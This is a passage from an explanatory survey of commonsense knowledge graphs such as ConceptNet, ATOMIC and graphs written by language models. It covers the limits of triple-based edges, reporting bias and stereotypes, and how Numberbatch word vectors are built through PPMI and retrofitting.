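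West and colleagues also report that the machine-written graph is more varied than the human one. This holds overall but not for every relation. For xReact, GPT-3 used about 2,000 different end terms across a million triples, while people used 12,000 across 62,000. GPT-3's answers for this relation averaged under two words, while people's averaged four.

Finally, they trained GPT-2 XL on the new graph, as in COMET. It scored 78.4% when trained on the unfiltered graph and 87.5% with the strictest filter, compared with 73.3% for GPT-3 itself and 81.5% for GPT-2 XL trained on the human-written triples.

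### Graphs from the models of 2025 and 2026

Later projects need far less preparation. One family, GPTKB, begins with a single topic. A language model writes triples about it, picks out the names among the end terms, and then writes triples about each of those. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a run that started from the engineer Vannevar Bush and produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar run on a stronger model, GPT-4.1, cost $14,000.

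These graphs hold encyclopedic facts more than common sense, but their builders have dealt with the problem of telling apart things that share a name, which ConceptNet mostly left alone. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, give each entity an identifier and a short description. When a new triple mentions "Munich", the model receives the whole triple and the descriptions of similar entries, then classifies the mention as the city, the film or something new. The resulting graph has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. When people checked 200 of the triples against the web, 94.5% were true and 2% false.

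In November 2026, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski released a tool that builds a knowledge graph from any language model on any topic (*GPTKB Studio*, 2026). They treat the graph as a record of what the model holds, including its mistakes. For example, one graph places the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base, when they are near the top. The researchers also call such a graph a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because a different prompt may bring out different facts.

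Common sense varies from place to place, and neither ConceptNet nor ATOMIC allows for this very well. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, used GPT-4o to write if-then triples about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They covered 65 subjects, from breakfast to inheritance, with five relations modelled on ATOMIC's. They then had the model break each step into smaller ones and add what came next, which produced chains of events. The model did this in English and in each country's own language, producing 37,363 triples in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

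Two native raters for each country judged samples. In each cell below, the first figure is for the English version and the second is for the local-language version.

| Country | Correct | Specific to that country | Chains that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% / 85% | 81% / 59% | 70% / 60% |
| Egypt | 89% / 83% | 57% / 13% | 96% / 90% |
| Indonesia | 81% / 71% | 40% / 42% | 72% / 74% |
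| Japan | 88% / 83% | 73% / 56% | 43% / 64% |

Results were generally better in English, which surprised Tonga and colleagues. GPT-4o evidently wrote less that was distinctively Egyptian in Arabic than in English, probably because of the text it was trained on. Since Egyptians do not know less about their own weddings when they speak Arabic, the table reflects GPT-4o at least as much as the four countries.

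Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *PCoKG*, used language models for the filtering too. Their 521,316 entries add a personality type to each ATOMIC-style triple, taken from the sixteen types of the Myers-Briggs scheme, which some psychologists criticize. One model answers in the role of a given type, two others argue over whether the answer fits, and a fourth decides. In one example, someone locks a friend's keys in the friend's car. The outgoing ENFP does it "just for fun" and to see the reaction, and the analytical INTJ does it to measure the friend's response time. Three psychology students rated a sample for fit with the assigned type, giving an average of 1.63 out of 2. Their ratings show that the answers match a trained reader's idea of each type, but nobody compared the answers with those of actual people of that type.

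### A copy of what the model holds

Suppose GPT-3 writes a graph containing (lemon, HasProperty, sour), and somebody gives the graph back to GPT-3 to improve its grasp of "lemon". The triple is there because GPT-3 had already learned from text to give it a high probability. A graph written by a model therefore cannot be an independent source of meaning for that model. Treating it as one would be like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

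West and colleagues' graph did contain some outside information, from the example triples in the prompts and the 10,000 human verdicts. But each verdict is a yes or a no, so together they carry at most 10,000 bits, which is very little for a graph of 2.5 million triples. The verdicts helped remove bad triples but added no new ones.

GPT-2 XL outperformed GPT-3 after training on a graph of GPT-3's unfiltered output. The graph probably did add something to GPT-2 XL, since a smaller model can learn from a larger one, but it need not have contained anything GPT-3 lacked. West and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL gained from concentrating on one kind of task, and that some of GPT-3's errors dropped out in the process. Better scores after training on a graph can therefore mean that a model expresses its knowledge more reliably, without having learned anything new.

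Graphs written by people differ in this respect. Most of the volunteers who told Open Mind Common Sense that lemons are sour had tasted one, and they were answering a direct question that ordinary writing seldom answers. ConceptNet can therefore give a model statements that were missing from its training text, although the model still receives them as text.

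## What an edge says and what it leaves out

Nearly everyone would accept (dog, HasA, tail), but it is hard to pin down what they would be accepting. It can't be that every dog has a tail,

$$\forall x\,(\text{Dog}(x)\to\text{HasTail}(x)),$$

because some dogs are born without one. "Most dogs have tails" is true, so perhaps an edge is correct if it fits more than half of the things its start term covers. That rule fails in both directions. People agree that birds lay eggs, although males and chicks don't, which leaves fewer than half of all birds. And more than half of all people live in Asia, but nobody would enter (person, AtLocation, Asia) as common sense.

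Researchers usually use a looser standard. Commonsense statements are plausible or typically true, according to *Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022). *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) describes them as what everyone would more or less expect in a given context, which is weaker than what logically follows. This suits the examples of tails and eggs well, but an edge has no place to record who expects something, in what context, or how confidently. ConceptNet's weights don't help much, because for edges from volunteers, they mostly reflect how many people entered the same statement.

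### Woods and the black telephone

In *What's in a Link*, Woods (1975) asked questions like these about the semantic networks that followed Quillian's, and complained that network designers seldom explained what their links meant. In one example, a node has a link to TELEPHONE and another to BLACK. The node might stand for the idea of a black telephone, or it might state that telephones are black, in which case it is unclear whether that means all telephones or only some. Woods called a link structural if it helps to build up a concept, and assertional if it states a fact about one.

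ConceptNet's format doesn't distinguish edges that help define a concept from edges that record incidental facts about it. For example, (canary, IsA, bird) gives part of what it is to be a canary, while (canary, AtLocation, cage) only records where people tend to keep canaries.

Suppose John's node has a HEIGHT link to "6 feet" and a HIT link to "Mary". Any reader can see that the first gives a measurement and the second records something John did. A program can't make that distinction unless somebody has written separate instructions for each label. Woods insisted that it was "not sufficient to leave it to the intuition of the reader". A later article, *Meaning and Links*, extends the same concerns to other ways of storing data, such as tables.

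As a remedy, Woods favoured tying each elementary statement to a procedure that would check it against a given situation and return true, false or sometimes no answer. A procedure for (dog, HasA, tail) would have to specify how many dogs to check and how many could be tailless without making the statement false. ConceptNet has no such procedures. Its documentation explains each relation in English with examples, which is enough for a human reader to understand it.

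Numbers and words like "every" are harder to represent in an edge. "Three lookouts saw two boats" can mean that the three of them together saw the same two boats. It can also mean that each lookout saw two boats, in which case there may have been as many as six, or that each boat had three lookouts watching it. A triple would reduce the sentence to something like (lookout, CapableOf, see boat), losing the difference between these readings.

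Woods also wanted networks to be able to represent a description without implying that anything fits it. If you need a wrench, for example, you may not need any particular one. In ConceptNet's format, (unicorn, HasA, horn) has the same form as (rhinoceros, HasA, horn). To recognize that unicorns don't exist, a program would have to find a separate edge marking them as mythical and know what that implies for all the other edges about them.

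### Renaming the nodes

A year after Woods's paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott gave a reason why such gaps are easy to miss. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he made fun of programmers who name code after what they hope it will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his advice that a programmer who has called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. Three pages of McDermott's paper are about the misuse of "is a", according to a short appreciation by Ireson-Paine.

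*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, reproduces an example of a network containing IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), which looks like a piece of knowledge about happiness. If you rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the network looks much less impressive, although nothing in it has changed except a name that only the human reader understood.

If every name in the graph were replaced with a code, (dog, HasA, tail) might become (G1, R7, G2). A reader could no longer tell that this was about dogs, but a program that worked only on the graph would run exactly as before, because it never used the meanings of the English names. For such a program, the meaning of R7 depends entirely on the rules for handling it. If those rules pass R7 links down from "bird" to "canary", R7 starts to behave a little like "has".

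The renaming test is a weaker objection to a program that combines the graph with text. Such a program uses the name "tail" to match the node with sentences about tails, and it could no longer do so if the node were renamed. The test is also a weaker objection to a whole graph than to a single edge, because renaming preserves the pattern of connections. Someone trying to work out what G1 stood for would get much further with 21 million renamed edges than with one.

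### Two good edges and a bad conclusion

A single doubtful edge does little harm if a person reads it, but edges do harm when a program combines them, which is what Quillian wanted networks for. Most people would accept every edge in the table below, but a program that simply follows them reaches conclusions nobody would accept.

| Edge | Next edge | Conclusion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
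| (rooster, IsA, bird) | (bird, CapableOf, lay eggs) | roosters lay eggs | which birds |
| (leash, Synonym, lead) | (lead, IsA, metal) | a leash is a metal | which "lead" |
| (Fido, IsA, dog) | (dog, IsA, species) | Fido is a species | whether IsA means "is one of" or "is a kind of" |

Separate nodes for the strap and the metal would prevent the mistake about leashes but not the one about roosters, because "bird" means the same thing in both edges. To prevent that one, somebody has to store an exception, like the one for ostriches. The mistake about Fido comes from the relation, which ConceptNet uses both for kinds of things and for individual instances.

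Woods noticed a related problem with shared nodes. If you hear about a dog that bit a man, and on another day about a dog with rabies, you need some reason to think they are the same dog. Likewise, some dogs guide blind people and some have rabies, but two edges that meet at "dog" don't show whether any guide dog has rabies.

Ordinary errors also build up along a chain. Raters in Hwang and colleagues' comparison accepted 88.6% of the edges from ConceptNet's commonsense part. If errors are independent, the chance that three such edges in a row are all acceptable is

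$$0.886^3\approx 0.70.$$

Even this is optimistic about the conclusion, since all six edges in the table are acceptable.

Triples also handle degree badly. A big ant is much smaller than a small elephant, so (queen ant, HasProperty, big) is correct only relative to other ants. One of Woods's examples, "John's height is greater than Sue's", needs a node for each height and a link between the two heights rather than between the people. Confidence comes in degrees too. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* collects human judgments of how likely each statement is, on a scale from very likely to impossible, but a volunteer filling in "A dog has ..." has no way to rate how likely the answer is.

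ConceptNet has negative relations, such as NotCapableOf. They have the same ambiguity about quantity, because (dog, NotCapableOf, swim) could mean that no dog can swim or that some dogs can't. More importantly, the great majority of false statements have no negative edge. A program can't assume that a statement is false because its edge is missing, since ConceptNet omits far more truths than it records. Woods criticised this assumption in passing. ConceptNet may have no edge from "whale" to "gills" because whales have no gills, or because nobody has added facts about whales.

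Lenat's observation that nobody eats while asleep shows that time is hard to represent with edges. (person, CapableOf, eat) and (person, CapableOf, sleep) are both correct, but no third edge could rule out doing both at once. In a 2015 review of commonsense reasoning, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus treated time and the hierarchy of kinds as separate subjects, each with its own formal methods, while ConceptNet handles both with the same plain links it uses for everything else. Woods listed time and tense, along with degrees of certainty, among the problems still to be addressed.

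The inferences an edge supports also depend on place. (fork, UsedFor, eating) holds wherever there are forks, but a program that concludes from it that a family in Kyoto is eating dinner with forks will probably be wrong, because chopsticks are more likely. ConceptNet's HasContext relation doesn't solve this, because it links a word to the field or dialect that uses it, not a statement to the place where it holds.

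### What goes without saying

The graphs lack some facts because people never mention them. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013, meaning that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats their example that the news mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes the bias to speakers trying to be efficient and helpful, which leads them to leave out what the listener already knows and focus on what is unusual.

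The effect can make a false statement more common than the true one. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) counted 238 literal statements in the English Wikipedia that fires are cold and 173 that they are hot. A program that collected facts by counting sentences might conclude that fires are usually cold, though no human reader would. The same paper qualifies Lenat's view that even books for small children leave common sense unstated. Some of these books do state it, because children are still learning it, and further training on such texts made language models better at producing commonsense statements.

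Reporting bias is a good reason to ask people directly, as Open Mind Common Sense did, but asking probably doesn't remove all of the bias. Someone who has to write a fact about lemons will choose one that sets lemons apart, such as their sourness. Few people will write that a lemon weighs something, or that it is still in the bowl after you leave the kitchen. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* gives a similar example about people, that someone who walks into a room is almost certainly blinking and breathing.

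The bias matters less for a program that can get such facts another way. In 2024, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, which introduced a test of basic world knowledge, still named the bias as a likely reason language models often struggled with commonsense questions. Models have improved a great deal since, so the bias evidently did not set a fixed limit on what they could learn from text.

### Accurate for whom?

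Edges leave out words like "most", "some" or "typically", so the people who rated the accuracy of these graphs had to supply them, and presumably did so generously. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often a person finds an edge reasonable. A program that applies (bird, CapableOf, lay eggs) to one particular bird will be right less often than that.

Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare a graph with. The limited overlap between ATOMIC 2020 and ConceptNet suggests that both leave out a great deal.

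There may not be a single body of common sense for a graph to cover. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts (2024) asked 2,046 people about 4,407 claims. They counted a claim as more commonsensical the more people agreed with it and the more aware they were that others did too. They measured collective common sense as the largest share of the claims that a given share of the people held in common. Only a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims.

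The result depends on which claims people are asked about, and the claims in this study were deliberately diverse. The most commonsensical were plainly worded statements of fact about everyday physical reality, and (dog, HasA, tail) fits that description. Common sense about how people feel and what they want may be less widely shared, which would be a bigger problem for ATOMIC than for ConceptNet. People's age and gender made no clear difference to how much they shared common sense, but how perceptive they were about other people did.

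The boundary between common sense and other knowledge is just as unclear. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), a survey of definitions, found that almost all researchers follow Liu and Singh, whose definition doesn't separate common sense from the knowledge people look up in reference works. The survey argues for drawing the line more carefully. Davis, whom it quotes, thinks this would be wasted effort and that the field is studying knowledge of the world.

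### Stereotypes and slurs

A stereotype can pass for common sense because many people repeat it. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) looked for stereotypes in ConceptNet and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements in English. They found that both resources portray some groups in unfairly positive or negative terms and cover groups unequally. Models that used ConceptNet showed similar biases. Filtering out the offending statements reduced the harm but made the models perform worse.

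The format makes such statements more damaging. "Some people think lawyers are dishonest" is true, but an edge that links "lawyer" to "dishonest" drops the words "some people think". Woods wanted networks to be able to represent a proposition without asserting it, and that ability would matter here.

Dictionary entries lost their context in the same way. In a post about ConceptNet 5.8, Speer explains that a dictionary can properly define a slur, mark it as offensive and note why not to use it. ConceptNet reduced such an entry to a link between the slur and an ordinary word. Links between words with related meanings work in both directions, so a person who looked up the ordinary word could get a list of hateful synonyms. Software that learned from the graph would also pick up the association.

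Since 2020, ConceptNet's software has been able to skip definitions that Wiktionary labels as offensive or as slurs, and a list of manually blocked edges covers cases that Wiktionary labels inconsistently. The software also drops meanings labeled archaic or obsolete, which removes some of the errors that come from ignoring time. Speer checked many of the results but could only do so in English, so slurs in other languages may have got through. The filtering made no significant difference to ConceptNet's test scores. Mehrabi and colleagues' filter probably lowered performance more because it removed statements about people, which models were using, and not just unwanted synonyms.

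### What the loose format is good for

Speer and colleagues defend ambiguous nodes as easy to match with text, and the same defence applies to the format as a whole. The format also makes collection easy, since anybody can complete "A fork is used for ...", whereas Cyc needed specialists. Precise statements are harder to search. When Woods worked out how a network could represent the lookouts and the boats properly, the single link between them became a path through several extra nodes. Woods accepted that one notation might not be both precise and easy to search, and that a precise store of facts might need a separate index of associations.

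A program can cope with the missing "most" and "some" if it treats an edge as a suggestion. When it reads a story about a rooster, it can retrieve the edge about birds and eggs, then use the story, or a language model's information about roosters, to judge whether the edge applies. Context also helps with "lead", since a sentence about walking a dog shows which meaning is relevant. This method gets weaker with each further edge the program follows, because the text is about the starting word and contains little information about the words in the middle.

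Contributors can also include degree, time and place in a triple by writing longer terms. ATOMIC 2020 lists "drinks too much coffee" as something that could stop a person from running out of steam, and the relation labels can't express "too much". A term like "dogs in hot countries in summer" is more accurate, but almost nothing links to it, because the longer a phrase is, the less likely anyone else is to have used it. This is why most phrases in the original ATOMIC lead to no further phrases.

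Easy collection helps correct reporting bias, because thousands of people can answer questions that no writer would bother to raise. It also helps with negation, but only when somebody thinks to deny something. It does nothing about stereotypes, because people can enter prejudice as easily as anything else that "everyone knows", and a graph that matches ordinary words will return that prejudice to people who looked up something innocent.

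## Turning a graph into word vectors

Most language software works on lists of numbers, so a graph is easier to use once each of its terms has a word vector. Vectors also suit ConceptNet's loose edges, because a program that only places "bird" near "egg" can't wrongly conclude that roosters lay eggs.

Speer, Havasi and Henry Lieberman made an early attempt in 2008 with AnalogySpace, which kept the relation labels. They made a table with a row for each term and a column for each feature an edge could give a term, such as "IsA fruit" or "UsedFor making drinks". They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds a much smaller set of columns that can be used to rebuild the table with the least error. The rebuilt table has numbers in cells that used to be empty. If the rows for lemons and limes are nearly the same, but only lemons have "UsedFor making drinks", the rebuilt table will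 have a positive number there for limes too. These numbers are guesses and can be wrong, like the inferred edges in the first ConceptNet.

Speer and Chin (2016), in *An Ensemble Method to Produce High-Quality Word Embeddings*, describe vectors of this kind as good for inference and direct similarity but not for relatedness. Coffee and a mug, for instance, are closely related but not alike. Most tests of word vectors measure relatedness, so later work on ConceptNet dropped the labels, beginning with a 2010 method called spectral association. Both procedures in the ConceptNet 5.5 paper also drop them.

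### Vectors from the graph alone

In the first procedure, Speer and colleagues make a table with a row and a column for every term. The cell for "lemon" and "sour" holds the total weight of the edges between them, regardless of label or direction. They leave out terms with fewer than three edges for now. The table serves the same purpose as counts of nearby words in text, but it uses a word's neighbours in the graph instead.

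Raw totals would give too much importance to terms like "person", which link to almost everything. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing each cell with what chance would produce:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{m_{ij}\,m}{m_i\,m_j}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the cell, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the totals for the two terms, and $m$ is the total for the table. Suppose the totals are 1,000,000 for the table, 50 for "lemon", 100 for "sour" and 20,000 for "person", and that "lemon" has a link of weight 2 to both "sour" and "person". The link to "sour" is 400 times as strong as expected by chance, which gives 5.99. The link to "person" is only twice as strong as expected, which gives 0.69.

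Speer and colleagues replace negative values with zero, giving positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). Pairs with no edge also get zero, so a missing edge counts the same as a link no stronger than chance, which is reasonable for a graph with so many gaps. They also smooth the totals, because the formula otherwise exaggerates links to rare terms.

Singular value decomposition then reduces each row to 300 numbers. Two terms with similar neighbours get similar vectors even if no edge connects them. Each term that was left out gets the average of its neighbours' vectors.

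These vectors, called ConceptNet-PPMI, come entirely from how terms are connected to other terms. The individual numbers in them have no meaning on their own, because rotating all the vectors together would change the numbers but not the cosine similarity between any two vectors.

### Retrofitting

The second procedure combines the graph with vectors that come from text. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, start with ready-made vectors and adjust them afterwards, so they don't need the original text. Each word's new vector should stay near its old one and also be near the new vectors of the words it is linked to. If $\hat q_i$ is the old vector of word $i$ and $q_i$ the new one, they look for the vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

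$$\Psi=\sum_i\Big[\alpha_i\|q_i-\hat q_i\|^2+\sum_{j}\beta_{ij}\|q_i-q_j\|^2\Big]$$

The inner sum runs over the neighbours of $i$. The number $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly a word's vector is kept near its original position, and $\beta_{ij}$ sets how strongly a link pulls the vectors of two words together.

To find the best position for one word, hold all the others still, count each link once, and set the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero:

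$$2\alpha_i(q_i-\hat q_i)+2\sum_j\beta_{ij}(q_i-q_j)=0$$

Solving for $q_i$ gives

$$q_i=\frac{\alpha_i\hat q_i+\sum_j\beta_{ij}q_j}{\alpha_i+\sum_j\beta_{ij}}$$

Each word's new vector is a weighted average of its original vector and its neighbours' current vectors. Since the neighbours' vectors change too, the program goes through all the words repeatedly. Faruqui and colleagues found that ten rounds were enough, and a graph of 100,000 words took about five seconds.

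They set $\alpha_i$ to 1 and $\beta_{ij}$ to 1 divided by the number of links word $i$ has. The new vector is then half the old vector and half the average of the neighbours, however many neighbours there are. (Strictly, the sum above counts each link from both ends, and these settings give its two ends different strengths. What the procedure really minimises is a slightly different sum, in which each link counts once and a word with more links holds more firmly to its old position.)

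Here is a made-up example in two dimensions. Three words have vectors from text, and the graph has two edges, (lemon, HasProperty, sour) and (lemon, IsA, fruit). The program updates the vectors from top to bottom.

| Word | From text | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | (0, 4) | (3, 3) | (2, 3.33) |
| sour | (4, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3, 3.67) |
| fruit | (8, 0) | (5.5, 1.5) | (5, 1.67) |

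In the first round, "lemon" moves halfway to (6, 2), the average of "sour" and "fruit", which puts it at (3, 3). "Sour" and "fruit" then each move halfway to the new "lemon". The cosine between "lemon" and "fruit" rises from 0 to 0.76, and the one between "lemon" and "sour" rises from 0.71 to 0.99. "Sour" and "fruit" have no edge between them, but their cosine also rises, from 0.71 to 0.85, because both have moved towards "lemon".

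With ConceptNet, the strength of a link depends on the edge weights. Speer and Chin first rescaled the weights so that each data source had an average of 1, since the sources do not use comparable scales. If several edges connect two terms, their weights are added. Each term's links are then scaled to a total of 1, so that terms with very many edges don't overwhelm the rest.

### Words that the text vectors lack

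Faruqui and colleagues' version can only adjust existing word vectors, while Speer and Chin's expanded retrofitting also creates vectors for terms that occur only in the graph. Such a term has no original vector to stay close to, so its $\alpha_i$ is 0. Its vector starts as all zeros and is then computed from its neighbours' vectors. For example, the Czech word "studený" can get a vector through its edge to the English "cold", even if the text contained no Czech.

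Speer and Chin update all the terms at once, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the program visits them:

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{\sum_j s_{ij}w_j+a_i\hat w_i}{1+a_i}\right)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from term $i$ to term $j$, $a_i$ is 1 if the term has a text vector $\hat w_i$ and 0 if not, and "normalise" means rescaling the result to length 1. Every term also has a link to itself. Without that link, a new term's position would depend only on where its neighbours were in the previous round, and it could swing back and forth without settling.

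English words can benefit from this too, because two English words that share translations move closer together. For other languages, the benefit depends on how well their words match English ones. In the earlier Japanese example, the words for cold and hot water would both get an edge to "water". That edge would determine much of their position, and only their other edges would distinguish them.

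Retrofitting also tends to move all vectors towards those of highly connected terms such as "person". Speer and colleagues correct this by subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one, then rescaling to length 1. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

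### ConceptNet Numberbatch in 2017

Speer and colleagues built ConceptNet Numberbatch from word2vec and GloVe, two well-known sets of English word vectors. Word2vec was trained on 100 billion words of Google News, and GloVe on 840 billion words and symbols of web text. The team retrofitted both sets, merged them, and reduced the result to 300 numbers per term.

The main tests compared two rankings of word pairs by relatedness, one from the vectors and one from people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Numberbatch scored .866 on MEN-3000, a set of mostly common words, and .601 on a set of rare words. It scored higher than the other vectors in the comparison, including those built from the graph alone, on all four such tests.

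Not all of this improvement came from the graph. Speer and Chin had built a similar system a year earlier from word2vec, GloVe, ConceptNet and a database of paraphrases, and tested it with parts left out.

| Vectors | Rare words | MEN-3000 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, the better of two downloads | .477 | .814 |
| GloVe with word forms merged and numbers rescaled | .528 | .841 |
| Full system without ConceptNet | .536 | .844 |
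| Full system | .596 | .859 |

ConceptNet added .060 on rare words but only .015 on MEN-3000, less than Speer and Chin gained on that test by cleaning up GloVe. When they left out the Wiktionary edges, about three quarters of the total, the rare-word score fell from .587 to .541, while the MEN-3000 score rose slightly, from .858 to .865. The gain on rare words therefore depends largely on the Wiktionary edges, and common words do just as well without them.

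Analogy questions are a harder test because they depend on how words are related, not just whether they are. Speer and colleagues used 374 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average college applicant | 57.0% |
| Numberbatch | 56.1% |
| Latent Relational Analysis (2006), which searched the web for nine days | 56.1% |
| word2vec | 48.6% |

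With so few questions, Numberbatch's true score could lie anywhere between 51% and 61%, so the order of the top three could easily change. For an analogy such as "fire is to hot as ice is to cold", the program added up three things:

- how near "fire" is to "ice", and "hot" to "cold";
- how well the step from "fire" to "hot" matches the step from "ice" to "cold";
- how well the step from "fire" to "ice" matches the step from "hot" to "cold".

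The first had a weight of 1, and tuning on half of the questions gave the second a weight of 0.2 and the third 0.6, so the program relied least on the comparison stated directly in the analogy. Much of its success probably came from choosing words that belonged together, which helps in an analogy test but is much less than knowing that heat is a property of fire.

Numberbatch did no better than other word vectors at choosing the more sensible of two endings for a four-sentence story. It was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 59.9% for LexVec, which is made from text alone. People agree on nearly every answer. The program averaged the vectors of the words in each ending and chose the ending closest to the story, so it was testing whether the ending stayed on topic. Speer and colleagues suggested 59% as the score that any method meant to represent events should beat.

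Numberbatch had its widest success in the SemEval 2017 competition, on a word-similarity task covering English, German, Italian, Spanish and Farsi. *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2* (Speer and Lowry-Duda, 2017) describes the version that came first in both parts of the task. It was best in every language except Farsi and in all ten language pairs. Its text vectors were all English, and it was linked to the other languages only through ConceptNet's edges.

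The task required an answer for every pair, even when a word had no vector. For such a word, Speer and Lowry-Duda's program looked for an English word with the same spelling. If there was none, it dropped letters from the end until it found words beginning with the remaining letters. Without these fallbacks and the averaging of neighbours, the score for pairs within a single language fell from .743 to .641. Adding ready-made vectors from text in the other languages made the results worse, but adding translated film subtitles raised the score to .759.

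### What happens to the labels

ConceptNet's edges lose their labels before they affect the vectors. The UsedFor edge from "net" to "catching fish" and the Antonym edge from "hot" to "cold" both just move two terms closer together. Direction is lost too, because an edge adds the same weight both ways, so (dog, HasA, tail) has the same effect as (tail, HasA, dog) would. In the lemon example above, replacing HasProperty with Antonym and "sour" with any other word that has the same text vector would give the same numbers.

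Speer and Chin recognised that antonyms were the worst case, since opposites are alike in most ways and differ in one that matters. For the SemEval version, Speer and Lowry-Duda removed Antonym and negative relations like NotUsedFor before retrofitting. This keeps the graph from pulling opposites together, but vectors from text already place "hot" near "cold", and removing the relations doesn't push them apart. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes a later form of retrofitting that trains a neural network to put synonyms as close together, and antonyms as far apart, as possible.

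Moving words closer together can also damage what the vectors had already learned from text. Faruqui and colleagues tested GloVe on analogies between word forms, such as "walking" and "walked". Retrofitting with synonyms from WordNet lowered its accuracy from 67.0% to 54.6%. On synonym questions from an English test for foreign students, the same change raised its accuracy from 89.7% to 94.8%.

Nearness between word vectors can still help distinguish words. Entrants in a 2018 competition had to decide whether a given attribute separates two words, as "stem" separates "mushroom" from "onions". Speer (2021), on the *ConceptNet blog*, explains how to do this using only Numberbatch, by checking whether the attribute is sufficiently closer to the first word than to the second. Speer's entry, which came second, combined this method with information from WordNet, Wikipedia and Google Books, but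 the simple version appeared to do about as well. The simple version needs someone to supply the attribute, though, and it doesn't show whether a mushroom has a stem, is a stem or grows on one.

Systems that consult the graph while answering a question, including many graph neural networks, can keep the labels.

### After fixed vectors

Numberbatch gives each word one fixed vector. Language models, which compute a new vector for each use of a word, have replaced such vectors for most purposes. Search software now mostly uses text-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector.

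The old vectors still compared well with newer models on isolated words. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) tested seven text-embedding models on the same kind of ratings. On MEN-3000, the best of them, an OpenAI model, scored .855, and Numberbatch scored .86. On SimLex-999, which measures similarity rather than relatedness, a Cohere model scored .69 and Numberbatch .64. The models reached these scores only when a phrase such as "Represent the semantic concept:" came before the word. With the bare word, one of them scored about zero.

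We can learn little about language models in general from such tests, since text-embedding models are built for longer text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that vectors taken from the language model LLaMA3-70B matched people's similarity ratings much better than fixed vectors did, including those with a separate entry for each word sense.

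Graph-enhanced vectors are still useful for languages with little text. In *GrEmLIn*, Gurgurov, Kumar and Ostermann (2024) made GloVe vectors for 87 such languages and added information from ConceptNet for 72 of them. They used the PPMI procedure to make vectors from the graph, merged these with the GloVe vectors for words found in both sets, then learned a general rule for moving the vectors of all the other words in the same way. Retrofitting, which they did not use, would have left every word outside the graph unchanged. E5, in the last column below, is a multilingual text-embedding model.

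| Task | Languages | GloVe | GloVe with ConceptNet | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 4 | .298 | .393 | .183 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 23 | .783 | .802 | .857 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | .412 | .442 | .545 |
| Topic of a text | 57 | .497 | .535 | .779 |

ConceptNet improved the average on all four tasks, but E5 was clearly better wherever the input was whole sentences. E5's poor result on single words may partly reflect the problem Ranjan found with bare words. The main attraction of fixed vectors here is that using one only means looking it up in a list, which a very cheap computer can do.

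Researchers still use retrofitting, though rarely with ConceptNet. In *Embedding Retrofitting*, Sharma (2026) tried it on a system that finds passages in a document collection and answers questions from them. The graph linked words that often occurred together in the documents. In one collection, strings of hashtags produced 69,311 links, most of them meaningless, and retrofitting with that graph made the answers 3.5% to 5.2% worse. After cleaning, 2,508 links remained, and a variant of retrofitting that smooths the changes from round to round made the answers 4.8% better.

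The damage from a bad graph is easy to believe, since the method moves linked words closer together. The gains are less certain because one collection had only 19 questions and the other 50, and the largest improvement, 33.8%, came from three questions. Sharma also lists the same number of words and links for both collections after cleaning, which can hardly be right for 512 financial documents and 45 legal ones.

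Linguists also use vectors built from a graph alone. Rubehn and List (2025), in *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings*, built their graph from word lists in 329 languages and dialects. Two concepts are linked if some language uses one word for both, as Yaqui does for "tree" and "forest", or if the word for one contains part of the word for the other. Each link's weight is the number of language families in which it occurs. The nodes are concepts that linguists have defined separately from any one language, so different meanings don't share a node as they do in ConceptNet. The graph vectors did better than fixed vectors from text on two of three tests, which used people's similarity ratings, recorded historical changes of meaning, and the words people say when given another word as a cue.

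## Giving a language model a commonsense graph

A program can keep ConceptNet's relation labels by looking up the relevant edges for each question. From 2019 on, researchers built systems that did this and fed the result to a language model. They compared the systems mainly on CommonsenseQA, a test built from ConceptNet.

### A test made from ConceptNet

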